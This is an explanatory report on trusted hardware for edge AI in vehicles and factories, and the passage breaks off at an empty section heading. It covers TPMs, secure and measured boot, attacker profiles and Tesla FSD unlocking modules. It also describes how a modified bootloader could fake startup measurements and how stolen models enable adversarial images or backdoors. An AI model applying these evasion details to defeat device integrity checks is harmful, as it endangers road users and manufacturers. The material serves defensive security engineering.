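# Trusted hardware for edge AI in vehicles and factories: protecting models and decisions from physical tampering

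## Edge AI and the argument for trusted hardware

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the machine whose data it uses, such as a car, delivery robot, security camera or production line, rather than in a data centre. The computer that runs it is called an edge device. Processing data locally lets machines react quickly, but it also puts the computer within reach of people who might tamper with it. Data centres have guards and locked cabinets, whereas a car may be parked on the street overnight, and whoever buys it owns the computer inside. Someone who opens that computer may be able to copy the AI model, which its maker may have spent years developing, or alter it so that the car behaves incorrectly.

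Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this. The term covers chips, and protected regions within chips, that help check the operating system as the device starts and make the AI model usable only if the check passes. Whether this protects the model and the decisions based on it depends on five separate claims. Following them requires some idea of what happens inside an edge device and of four basic security tools.

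### Why cars and factories compute locally

The most obvious reason to run AI on the device is delay. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 28 metres a second, so it travels nearly three metres during a tenth of a second's wait for a distant server. Data volume is another reason. One high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 gigabits of uncompressed video every second, and a car may carry several cameras. Compression greatly reduces this, but mobile networks have gaps, and a car must still be able to brake for people in a tunnel without a signal. Some factories keep their control networks off the internet entirely.

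Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) gives cost, free choice of model, and sovereignty (control over where data and systems reside) as further reasons to run AI at the edge. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adds privacy. Its examples include drones that make their own decisions and sensors that detect when a part on a production line is about to fail.

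Few of these systems work entirely without the cloud. In a May 2025 post, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, described the usual compromise, in which urgent work stays on the device and heavier work goes to a data centre. The devices range from battery-powered sensors running tiny models on very little power to robot computers with powerful graphics processors. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, point out that small devices often lack the processing power, memory or energy for demanding security measures, so a protection that suits a factory gateway may be too demanding for a sensor.

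### From a camera frame to a brake

In a car that uses a front camera to detect pedestrians, for example, the image sensor converts light into numbers and sends them over a cable as a frame. A device driver, which is operating-system code that handles a particular piece of hardware, receives the frame and puts it in memory. The operating system allocates memory, processor time and hardware access to all the other programs, so whoever controls it can usually read or change the data those programs are using. This is why so much of the effort in trusted hardware goes into checking the operating system.

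Another program then prepares the frame, for instance by shrinking it and adjusting its brightness. Next, the runtime, the software that loads the model and carries out its calculations, runs the model on the frame. The model consists of its layer structure and its weights, the millions or billions of numbers fixed by training. An accelerator, a chip built to do many multiplications at once, does most of the arithmetic. The model outputs a list of objects with scores, such as a pedestrian slightly left of centre with a score of 0.94. A control program compares the score with a threshold, takes the car's speed into account, and sends a braking request over the vehicle's internal network to a separate brake controller. In a factory, a similar chain might end at the motors of a robot arm.

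Firmware underlies all of this. It is the code stored in the device that starts its chips before the operating system loads. Oesch and colleagues stress that the security of the whole system depends on how the model, runtime, memory, processor, accelerator, firmware and physical device work together. The braking example shows why. A saboteur could leave the model untouched and raise the control program's threshold so high that no pedestrian would trigger braking. A thief would want the model's weights, which are at different times in storage, in memory and on the connection to the accelerator.

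### Hashes, signatures, keys and the TPM

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether its input is one line of text or a ten-gigabyte model. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A device that holds the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the model. The stored hash is the weak point, because the device cannot detect a change if an attacker replaces both the model and the hash.

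Digital signatures deal with that problem. The manufacturer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one, and puts the public one into every device. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. The device can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can use that key to produce a new one. The device therefore needs no secret for the check, though its public key must be protected from replacement by an attacker. Flores, Lin and Reyes, writing for the security company Trend Micro, recommend signatures or hashes for AI model files and give the example of a camera that records only when its model detects something of interest. If a corrupted model mistakes a burglar for something harmless, the camera records nothing. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was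 any good when the manufacturer signed it.

An encryption key is a secret number that makes data unreadable and, in the simplest schemes, also makes it readable again. A thief who copies an encrypted model without its key gains very little. But the device needs the key at some point to run the model, so it must store the key where a thief cannot read it and follow a rule about when the key may leave that place.

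The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can provide both. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) describes it as a chip that holds a machine's keys and records measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash of a piece of code. The TPM can sign this record so that another computer can examine it, and it can withhold a stored secret unless the record matches expected values. Another component has to supply the measurements, because the TPM does not inspect the computer itself, as explained in *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a common vocabulary for checking the state of remote machines published by the Internet Engineering Task Force.

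TPMs follow a common specification, and version 185 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026. They come in several forms, which Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025) ranks by strength:

| Form of TPM | How it works | Protection, according to the Trusted Computing Group |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate security chip | Highest; designed and evaluated to resist tampering |
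| Integrated | Dedicated hardware inside a chip that also does other work | Resists software bugs; not specifically designed to resist tampering |
| Firmware | Protected code on the main processor | Separated from the processor's other programs |
| Software | An emulator of a TPM | Fewer security capabilities; suited to prototypes |
| Virtual | A TPM provided to each virtual machine in a cloud | Offers the same commands as a physical TPM |

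More than two billion devices have a TPM, according to the same article, but not all edge computers do. SecurityInfoWatch's *zededa secedge partner to strengthen security for arm edge ai deployments* (2026) reports that many devices with Arm processors, a design common in embedded computers, have no hardware TPM, according to the security companies ZEDEDA and SecEdge. The two companies offer a product for these devices.

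### What "trusted" means

Engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security policy, and "trustworthy" if it will not fail. Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020) adopts this definition from the US National Security Agency and gives the example of an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy.

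A trusted chip is thus one that other things rely on, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A designer would normally want as few trusted parts as possible, since a failure in any of them can make the whole system fail. Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, a choice that one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that may guide that choice. A car maker can rely on a TPM because a laboratory has tested it thoroughly, or because the chip was cheap and the deadline close, and the chip is "trusted" in either case.

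The related term "root of trust" means the hardware and the fixed code that runs first, which everyone has to assume behave correctly because nothing below them can check them. Marketing makes this assumption easy to forget. The Trusted Computing Group writes that a device starts only if it is in a "trustworthy state", but this means only that the device's measurements match values somebody approved.

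### Five separate things to protect

"Secure" is an equally slippery word, and Oesch and colleagues replace it with five goals. In the car that looks for pedestrians they come to this:

- The model and its keys stay secret, so that a competitor who buys the car cannot extract the weights.
- The model, its configuration and its updates keep their integrity. Nobody swaps in other weights or installs a forged update.
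- Inference, the running of the model on new data, executes correctly from input to output. The result that reaches the control program is the one that the approved model computes from the actual frame.
- The model is robust to hostile inputs, such as a pattern on a coat that makes its wearer invisible to the detector. The survey places the protection of training data under this heading as well.
- The manufacturer can contain a compromise and recover from it across the fleet, so that one captured car does not endanger all the others of the same type.

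These goals are independent. A model whose weights nobody has stolen can still mistake a doctored image for an empty road, and a model released through the manufacturer's official channel can contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. Keeping the weights secret does not guarantee their integrity either, because an attacker who never learns them may still be able to replace them. The claim that a chip "secures the AI" therefore means little unless the goal is specified.

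### The argument in five premises

The case for trusted hardware in edge AI is rarely written out in full. Put as an argument, it has five premises:

1. Attackers can physically reach the device.
2. A check during startup can establish which operating system is running.
3. The manufacturer or owner can make the model usable only after that check has passed.
4. The hardware that enforces this withstands a person who holds the device and can open, measure and modify it.
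5. Verified software and an unaltered model yield uncorrupted decisions.

Trusted hardware therefore protects both the model and the decisions of an edge device that an attacker has physically captured.

Trusted hardware is needed because attackers can physically reach the device; otherwise, ordinary network security might be enough. The mechanism consists of the startup check and the conditional release of the model. The release is only as reliable as the check, because if the check is wrong, the key goes to the wrong software. Physical resistance must be a separate premise, since a mechanism may stop every network intruder and still fail against someone with a soldering iron and an oscilloscope. The last premise extends the argument from software to behaviour. A company worried only about theft of its model can do without this premise, but it is essential to protecting pedestrians, who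 gain little from keeping the weights secret.

All five premises concern a single device. None of them covers recovery across a fleet, the last goal in the Oak Ridge survey, so even if the argument is sound, a manufacturer would still have to work out how to recover its fleet after the first successful attack.

### Who makes the argument

The Trusted Computing Group comes closest to asserting the whole chain from physical resistance to sound decisions. In a May 2025 post, it wrote that TPMs preserve a system's integrity "from sensor to inference" and help models to "perform as intended, even in hostile environments". Three months later it went further, recommending a discrete TPM for a car's brake controller and promising that the protected device "will not be hacked even via sophisticated measures".

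The May 2025 post also describes a working product, the firmware TPM from member company SecEdge. The application is stored encrypted on the device and locked to that device. When someone starts the model, a program in a protected region of the processor verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory.

Microsoft makes a more limited case. It accepts that attackers may have physical access to the device, and it wants evidence about the device's software before anyone releases weights, keys or data to it. It does not claim that this evidence ensures good decisions. It also asks for separate evidence of where the model came from, and for a program outside the model that applies fixed rules to the model's proposed actions. Dangerous or irreversible actions should also need independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe.

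The chip maker Infineon (2026) announced a TPM for Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. The company says that operators can verify at any point in a robot's working life that its software is genuine and unmodified, and that the chip protects the keys of proprietary AI models. NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* guidance for security architects recommends encrypted storage and startup measurements for devices kept in places such as shop offices and unlocked IT closets. Bos and Sawyer, in *Rethinking Security for Edge AI*, an article illustrated by the chip maker NXP, also argue for an unbroken chain from the startup check to the protected model.

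Several of these parties sell what they recommend. Infineon estimates that a humanoid robot contains about 500 dollars' worth of semiconductors and expects security parts to take a growing share as regulation matures. The Trusted Computing Group is a not-for-profit with vendor-neutral specifications, but the companies behind it make processors, computers and TPMs. Microsoft and Intel were among those that announced its formation (Fisher, 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). The board listed in Trusted Computing Group (2016) included both, along with AMD and Infineon, and the chip designer Arm joined in May 2025.

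A commercial interest does not make a technical claim false, but it is a good reason to look for independent tests. Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge are more independent, and they support part of the argument. They regard gatekeeping, which means releasing a model only to a device shown to be in an approved state, as the most useful job for a protected processor region at the edge. They are much more guarded about physical resistance, and write that anyone who claims it should state which physical attacks were tested, which were mitigated and which were left out of scope.

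## Why devices in vehicles and factories are exposed

The first premise is that attackers can physically reach the device, which is obvious for a car. It is harder to say who would attack it, what they could do after opening it, and whether an attack on one device should concern the owners of other devices.

### What counts as physical tampering

Physical tampering means using physical access to hardware to read, change or disturb it in a way its maker did not intend. Examples include copying the storage chip, clipping an extra module onto a car's internal wiring, and measuring a processor's power use through the open case.

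Remote intrusion needs only a network connection. In 2021 hackers remotely got into 150,000 live cameras from the security company Verkada, which had neglected basic measures such as unique and complex passwords. Oesch and colleagues recount that the cameras ran AI on site.

Attackers can also deceive a sensor from outside the device. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after false GPS signals confused one of its systems, according to the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, a yearly count of cyberattacks on industry and transport (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026). The false information came in through the antenna, so a check of the ship's software would probably have found nothing wrong.

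Some cases are close to the line between physical tampering and other intrusions. The same count includes pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley where pranksters replaced the spoken messages, most likely over Bluetooth with a default password. They had to stand nearby, but they used an ordinary wireless connection, so this was a short-range intrusion. Inserting a device between a car's camera and its computer is physical tampering, even if the aim is only to deceive. *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle* (Suriyanarayanan and Iacob, 2026) lists such tampering with sensors and interfaces among the threats to automated cars, alongside compromised computers and communication links.

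A defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. In July 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) issued an advisory on remote attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run industrial machinery. IC3 told owners of Rockwell controllers to turn the physical mode switch to "run", which blocks program changes over the network. This works well against remote intruders but poorly against someone who can open the cabinet and reach the switch.

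### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers with physical access range from a curious driver to a chip laboratory. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four attacker profiles by what each can do. The table gives examples of each profile for a car and for a factory gateway, a computer that collects data from the machines on a production line and may run AI models on that data.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example: car | Example: factory gateway |
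|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Choose inputs and observe the device's normal outputs | Shows the camera altered road signs and notes what the dashboard displays | Puts scratched parts on the conveyor and notes which ones the inspection model rejects |
| Software control | Control an application, a driver or the operating system | Takes over the operating system through a flaw in an app | Logs in as administrator with a stolen maintenance password |
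| Device capture | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or radio emissions, and try limited fault injection | Buys the computer from a scrapped car and connects instruments to it | Swaps the gateway during a repair and takes the old one home |
| Laboratory access | Also open the chip's package and probe the circuits inside | Pays a chip laboratory to examine the driver-assistance processor | Sends the same laboratory a gateway from a surplus dealer |

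A debug interface is a connection that engineers use to inspect a chip during development. Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip, for example by altering its supply voltage, to cause an error that an attacker can exploit.

The profiles are not a strict hierarchy. Attackers can trigger some faults from software without going near the device, and stealing a computer does not automatically give a thief control of the protected region inside its processor. The profiles also leave out effort, so device capture covers both a teenager with ten minutes in a car park and a company with ten weeks in a workshop, although they can achieve very different things. Oesch and colleagues therefore want security claims to specify how many queries or measurements the attacker can make, what time and equipment they have, and how many devices they have captured. They treat compromised suppliers and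 stolen signing keys as separate scenarios.

### Unwatched for ten years

Embedded devices, which are computers built into other products, often work unsupervised in hostile surroundings. The Austrian company sigma star gives sensors and shop payment terminals as examples in its January 2026 guide to TPMs in embedded devices. A laptop also lacks a data centre's guards, but its owner can lock it away.

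These devices also stay in use much longer than PCs. According to sigma star, a typical PC lasts three to five years, while embedded systems can last more than ten. A car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in 2036, when attackers will have tools that its designers could not test against. Updates help only with flaws that software can fix, and someone has to keep supplying them. The security chip also has its own firmware, which the manufacturer is responsible for updating on an embedded device.

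Over a device's life, many people will have unsupervised access to it. A car may pass through several workshops, a leasing company, two or three owners and finally a scrapyard. Installers and maintenance contractors handle an industrial gateway, which may end up with a surplus dealer when the factory replaces it. Microsoft points out that devices without a connection cannot rely on live detection or revocation, the withdrawal of a device's access. If a remote gateway stops responding, its manufacturer may not know whether it has lost its signal or someone is taking it apart.

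According to sigma star, embedded devices have the advantage of running software that serves a single purpose, so the manufacturer can closely control what runs on them. That should make a list of approved software easier to maintain than on an office PC, where people install whatever they need.

The largest difference between a PC and an embedded device is that the embedded device's manufacturer often has to protect its firmware, algorithms and data from the device's owner, whereas a PC's owner protects his own files from other people. Microsoft describes a similar situation for AI, in which the provider's model runs on infrastructure that the customer owns and operates. Locks and guards don't protect the provider if the customer is the attacker, because the customer controls them.

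### Drivers who unlock their own cars

The best-documented recent cases involve Tesla owners. Tesla uses software to block Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise, where regulators have not approved it. In April 2026 Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* described small modules, priced at around 500 euros, that plug into the car's CAN bus, the network that links its electronic control units, and bypass this block. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla had detected such modules and switched FSD off remotely.

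South Korea has the most detailed figures. It allows FSD only in Teslas built in the United States, which a trade agreement exempts from some local certification. These make up 4,292 of the country's 180,684 registered Teslas, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. The legislator Park Yong-gap disclosed the 85 attempts, which were those known by 28 April 2026. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told the same outlet that the motive is price. An American-built Tesla costs about 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, and FSD adds another 8 to 9 million. The owner of a Chinese-built car can therefore buy a 500-euro module instead of spending up to 29 million won (nearly 20,000 dollars) more on an American-built car with FSD. The owner risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

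By October, South Korean police had identified 80 Tesla drivers and seized 21 devices. The police referred the 80 to prosecutors, according to *테슬라 'FSD' 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) in the daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), though Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, writes of arrests. Some drivers had bought finished modules from Europe or China, and one, an IT worker, had built his own from information on the code-sharing site GitHub. Loynds attributes the unlocking program to a Dutch developer who published it there. The same trick works so widely because Tesla puts the same computer into every car, whether or not the local authorities allow the feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*.

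Tesla Korea treated this as a security flaw and reported it to the transport ministry as a cybersecurity threat, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. The physical tampering was mild. The owners plugged in a device, and none of these accounts mentions anyone opening a chip or extracting a model. A module that only sends messages over the car's network may not need to change the operating system, so a startup check would not detect it. The Korean cases are good evidence that ordinary owners will tamper with their cars when the saving is large enough, but they provide no evidence that such owners could defeat a security chip.

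Other owners want to disable a safeguard. Electrek also describes devices that suppress the prompts a Tesla uses to check that its driver is paying attention, and considers them arguably more dangerous than the unlocking modules. The American road safety regulator had already stopped the sale of some earlier products of this kind. In China, resentment is also a motive. *小螺号｜特斯拉FSD破解引风波* (白, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, notes that some Chinese owners paid tens of thousands of yuan for FSD as long as seven years ago and are still waiting for the full version. It considers the unlocking legally indefensible but blames the undelivered promises for the grey market. Shortly before the commentary appeared, a motoring website had live-streamed a road test of an unlocked Tesla, and Tesla had sent the site a legal notice.

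An attacker who wants more than an extra feature can buy a second-hand car, or only its computer, and study it for months. The purchase is legal, and the manufacturer may never learn of it. Researchers have examined both Tesla's Autopilot computer and an industrial computer made by Moxa in a laboratory.

### Insiders and empty sites in industry

The people most likely to touch a factory device seldom own it. Operators and cleaners walk past the cabinet every day, and a contractor's technician may have a good reason to open it. The factory's owner normally wants the machine to work as designed, and so has reason to help the manufacturer prevent sabotage. The owner is less certain to help prevent copying, because a company that has paid for a model on one production line might want to copy it to others.

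The classic insider case took place in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. A former engineer of the contractor that had installed the sewage control system interfered with it and caused a significant spill. He also altered and suppressed alarms before the police caught him. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, puts the cost at 176,000 Australian dollars for the council and more than 500,000 for the contractor. The engineer sent his commands by radio and did not need to open cabinets, so the case is evidence of a resentful insider's knowledge and motives rather than of physical tampering.

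Wind farms and pumping stations often have no staff on site. In the 29 December 2025 attack on the Polish energy sector, attackers entered through an internet-facing VPN device at a wind farm, moved through a cellular router to a PLC, and from there reached the control network of a heat and power plant, according to Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*. They did not need physical access, but the network did not block direct connections between remote sites, so someone who broke into the right cabinet at an unstaffed site might have got just as far.

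Tampering can also be hard to recognise afterwards. *Follow-up analysis of the 29 December 2025 energy sector incident*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, identifies the controller the attacker had worked from, but it was damaged and the team's laboratory could not recover any data from it. CERT Polska asks operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. If someone damaged a gateway while trying to read its memory, the factory could easily assume the device was faulty and order a replacement.

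### How little anyone counts

Nobody appears to publish a systematic count of physical tampering with edge AI devices. Ginter and colleagues found 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in industry and transport during 2025, down from 76 the year before. They sort the attackers into ransomware gangs, nation states, hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) and unknown attackers, with no category for insiders or physical tampering. They also leave out attacks that only stole data, so a technician who copied a model from a gateway would not appear in their figures. They say the true number is certainly higher, but they do not believe that many serious attacks remain hidden.

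Specialists in insider threats also have trouble finding cases. In May 2026 Dawn Cappelli of Dragos, an industrial security company, publicly asked for insider cases from industrial sites. She kept hearing that insiders were a top concern, but her team had no cases. In *How can Dragos not have OT insider incidents in their OT CERT?* (Energy Central, 2026), a writer replied that he had documented many and would not give them away for free. Public information does not show whether insider tampering is rare or the records are in private hands.

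There is some reason to think physical tampering is rare. Ginter and colleagues expect even nation states to choose the cheapest method that works, and cheap remote methods still do. In April 2025 an intruder guessed or otherwise exploited a weak password on a Norwegian dam's web control panel and raised the water flow by 497 litres a second for four hours. Few attackers need physical access while such panels are online. If factories close these gaps, physical attacks may become relatively more attractive, but this is conjecture, not a finding from the incident figures.

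The vehicle figures are better but also incomplete. There were 85 attempts among the roughly 176,000 Korean Teslas that are not allowed to use FSD, or about one for every 2,000 cars. This is a minimum because privacy law restricts the authorities' access to vehicle data, and Tom's Hardware reports that suspects exchanged tips on hiding the activation logs. The OECD's *Illegal Activation of Tesla FSD AI System in South Korea* (2026) lists the same 85 cases as an AI incident, so it is not an independent count.

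The first premise therefore holds for cars, because an owner who wants to attack the device already has it. Insiders and contractors in factories also have physical access, but there is very little public evidence that they use it to tamper with AI devices.

### Whether one captured device matters

Bos and Sawyer observe that an attack on a single edge system usually has limited scope, while a successful attack on a cloud service can do far more damage. An attacker who spends a month physically breaking into one car's computer gains access to only that car, but a flaw that can be exploited over the internet may give attackers access to thousands. On this view, physical attacks do not scale, and a manufacturer should spend its security budget on the network first.

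The objection is right if the captured device contains nothing that works elsewhere. Suppose breaking into one device costs *C*, including equipment, working time and any units ruined along the way. An attacker who finds a secret that *N* devices share spends *C*/*N* per victim, but if every device has its own secret, the attacker has to start again each time and spends *C* per victim.

Suppose *C* is 200,000 euros and the fleet has 100,000 cars. If all the cars share one secret, the attack costs two euros per car. Giving each car its own secret raises that to 200,000 euros per car, or 20 billion for the fleet, so nobody will attempt to attack the whole fleet. A manufacturer could also give each group of 1,000 cars its own secret, which would make the cost 200 euros per car.

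The attacker must also deliver the attack to each victim, at a cost *d*. The full cost per victim is then *C*/*N* + *d* with a shared secret and *C* + *d* without one. Over a network, *d* may be close to zero. If someone has to visit every car, *d* can exceed all the other costs, and the scaling objection largely applies again. The Korean owners removed this obstacle by fitting the modules themselves, and some paid for them. A saboteur cannot expect owners to help and would normally need a network or an update channel to reach the rest of the fleet.

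*N* depends on what the devices share. For example, if they share a decryption key, an attacker who copies it from one device can decrypt the stored model on all of them. sigma star recommends giving each device a unique key and designing servers so that one compromised device cannot affect the operation of others.

Unique keys do not protect against a flaw in the firmware, which is usually identical across a product line. An attacker who reads the firmware from a captured device can search it for flaws at leisure and learn how the device communicates. Oesch and colleagues warn that this knowledge can then support attacks on devices still in the field. Those attacks can be carried out remotely, without physical access to each device.

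The model is the hardest thing to keep separate from car to car. A manufacturer can encrypt it with a different key for each car, but every copy decrypts to the same weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the price of stealing the weights is *C*, however many cars there are. An attacker who wants to cause accidents can use the stolen model to develop images that it misreads, and show them to other cars. According to Oesch and colleagues, such images often also fool different models trained for the same task. They worry even more about an attacker who installs a model with a subtle backdoor. Bos and Sawyer emphasise the limited scope of single attacks, but they also regard deliberate changes to a model's behaviour in the field as particularly critical.

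Trusted hardware is mainly meant to raise *C*, the cost of breaking into one device. Giving devices separate secrets reduces *N*, the number of devices that share a secret. Against an attacker who wants a shared key, making the chip ten times as expensive to break has the same effect as splitting the fleet into ten groups with different keys. Splitting the keys does little to protect a model that every car shares, so the manufacturer has to rely on a high *C* and a plan to limit the damage if one device is compromised.

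## Checking the operating system at startup

The second premise is that a check during startup can establish which operating system is running. The operating system cannot check itself, because a modified one could report that it is unmodified. A program that runs before it has to check it, a still earlier one has to check that program, and so on back to code that nobody can change.

### From fixed code to the file system

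When a chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program that its manufacturer built into the silicon. The boot ROM and the hardware it relies on form the device's root of trust.

The boot ROM loads the next program from storage and checks its signature with the manufacturer's public key. An attacker must not be able to replace that key, but permanent memory on a chip is scarce, so many chips store only a hash of the key, in fuses. A fuse is a bit that the manufacturer can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide gives the example that a fuse value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, which would require the last bit to return to 0. With the hash in fuses, the key itself can be kept in ordinary storage. The boot ROM hashes the key it finds there, compares the result with the fuses, and uses the key only if they match.

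Each program then checks the next one. NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow* describes the stages on a widely used family of edge AI computers. The boot ROM loads the first bootloader, MB1, and verifies that it carries NVIDIA's signature. A separate security controller, which stores the keys, helps with this step. MB1 sets up the memory and the firewalls inside the chip, then loads a second bootloader, MB2, which runs on the main processor. UEFI, a standard type of firmware also found in PCs, runs next and loads the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

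The keys in the fuses cover this chain only as far as UEFI, which uses a separate set of keys to check the kernel. The manufacturer has to set up both. If it sets up only the first, a fully verified bootloader will load any kernel. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot*, a guide for an industrial processor, lists similar gaps, including a bootloader that reads its settings from an editable file and debugging tools left in the finished product. Either can let unverified software run even though every signature is valid.

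The kernel is also only a small part of what the device runs. The other programs, including the software that runs the AI model, are in a file system that may be several gigabytes, which would take too long to hash at every start. Texas Instruments recommends dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks the file system piece by piece as programs read it.

To use dm-verity, the manufacturer divides the file system into blocks, typically of 4 kilobytes, and hashes each one. It packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats the process until one hash remains. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte block holds 128. A 4-gigabyte file system has about a million blocks, which three layers of hash blocks reduce to a single root hash. If an earlier startup stage has verified the root hash, it has indirectly verified all 4 gigabytes. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks it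 against the hashes above it and returns an error if they don't match. Legitimate changes would also alter the root hash, so dm-verity works only for files that the device never needs to write. The device must store logs and settings elsewhere and protect them another way.

### Stopping the device or recording what it runs

Secure boot halts startup if it finds an invalid signature. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, sends the hash to the TPM, and then runs the next stage regardless of the hash. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls the results a chain of trust and a chain of measurements, respectively.

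Secure boot checks only that the software was signed with the right key. It accepts two releases signed two years apart equally, and it produces no record that another computer could examine. Measured boot produces a record that can distinguish the two releases and even show a changed setting, but it doesn't stop a malicious kernel from running, and the car may already be on the road by the time anyone checks the record.

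In *Trustworthy Secure and Measured Boot on a Raspberry Pi 4*, Woltjen, Jakobi and colleagues combined secure boot and measured boot on this cheap single-board computer, whose industrial version is the basis of several factory products. In their simplest design, secure boot protects the bootloader and measured boot covers the kernel. An attacker who swaps the storage card can still start a modified kernel, but another computer can detect the change from the measurements. If the manufacturer also requires a signature on the kernel, the device will not start with a modified one. Woltjen and colleagues want industrial systems never to shut down because of a false alarm, so a factory might reasonably record a changed kernel and investigate it without stopping the line.

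Car makers mostly prefer to block software that fails the signature check. Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, attribute this to the predictable behaviour that safety engineering requires. The check usually involves a hardware security module (HSM), here a protected part of the control unit's main chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. TPMs are uncommon in production control units, according to Medam and Bruce, because of their cost, their relatively slow command interface and their poor fit with automotive safety and lifecycle requirements. The Trusted Computing Group therefore departs from common practice when it recommends a discrete TPM for the brake controller. A car maker that wants to release an AI model only to particular software versions will probably have to add some form of measurement to its existing design.

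### How a TPM accumulates measurements

A TPM stores startup measurements in its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which it usually has 24. Software cannot write a chosen value into the PCRs used for startup. It can only "extend" a register, which makes the TPM combine the old value with a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. These registers return to their initial value, usually zero, only when the device restarts, according to ZEDEDA's *Overview of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in EVE-OS*, which documents an operating system for edge devices.

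As a toy example, let H(p, m) = (31p + m) mod 101, where p is the old register value, m is the measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the bootloader has measurement 17, the kernel 42 and the file system 8. Someone then alters the kernel, changing its measurement to 43.

| Component measured | Approved kernel | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | (31 × 0 + 17) mod 101 = 17 | (31 × 0 + 17) mod 101 = 17 |
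| Kernel | (31 × 17 + 42) mod 101 = 64 | (31 × 17 + 43) mod 101 = 65 |
| File system | (31 × 64 + 8) mod 101 = 73 | (31 × 65 + 8) mod 101 = 3 |

The register ends at 3 instead of 73, although the file system is the same. The order of measurement also matters. Measuring the original kernel before the bootloader would give 93.

The toy function is not secure. The altered kernel makes the next measurement itself, so it could send 78 instead of 8, and the register would still end at 73. Anyone can find 78 with a little arithmetic. SHA-256 has no known shortcut for finding such a number, so an attacker would have to try about 2^256 measurements to reach a chosen value. A malicious program can add measurements after its own, but it cannot remove its own measurement from the register while the device stays on.

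The final value can show that the startup differed from the approved one, but not which part differed. The device therefore keeps an event log in ordinary storage, with an entry for each measurement. A verifier recalculates the final value from the log. If the result matches the value in the TPM, the verifier can compare each entry with a list of approved software. An attacker can edit the log, but the result will then no longer match the value in the TPM. ZEDEDA's sample log has at least 216 events, including one with the settings passed to the kernel.

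The main startup log does not always contain every measurement. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) recorded every command between virtual computers and software TPMs instead of relying on the logs. They concentrated on systemd, the program that starts background services on most major Linux distributions, and started each version from 245 to 258 a thousand times. In the basic configuration, the main log matched the commands. But when they enabled measurement of disk-encryption keys or individual files, those measurements appeared in separate logs. A verifier that reads only the main log cannot reproduce the register values and may reject a healthy device. They also found that systemd's bootloader had been measuring the kernel's settings since 2016, five years before the documentation mentioned it.

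A careful engineer can solve these bookkeeping problems for a fixed device. An unmeasured component is a more serious problem because it leaves no trace in the register or the log. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge that their tool cannot detect such components.

### Why measurement starts late on Arm devices

In a PC, the UEFI firmware handles much of this process. Most embedded computers with Arm processors have no UEFI and start with the chip maker's boot ROM and a bootloader. According to sigma star, measured boot on these computers often begins only after the boot ROM and the first bootloader have run.

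The Raspberry Pi 4's official bootloader has no TPM driver, and outsiders cannot add one because the code is closed. Woltjen and colleagues therefore start measuring in U-Boot, an open-source bootloader that runs second. U-Boot puts the kernel's hash in PCR 8 and the initial file system's hash in PCR 9. PCR 0, which the Trusted Computing Group's profile reserves for the platform's firmware code, receives only U-Boot's version string.

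A modified U-Boot could therefore start any kernel and send the TPM the measurements of the approved one. In the toy example, it would send 17, 42 and 8, and the register would end at 73 whichever kernel was running. Secure boot has to prevent this by checking U-Boot's signature and refusing to start a modified copy. The measurements on such a device are only as reliable as that check, so an attacker can fake them if the manufacturer enables measured boot alone.

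### Old versions and spare keys

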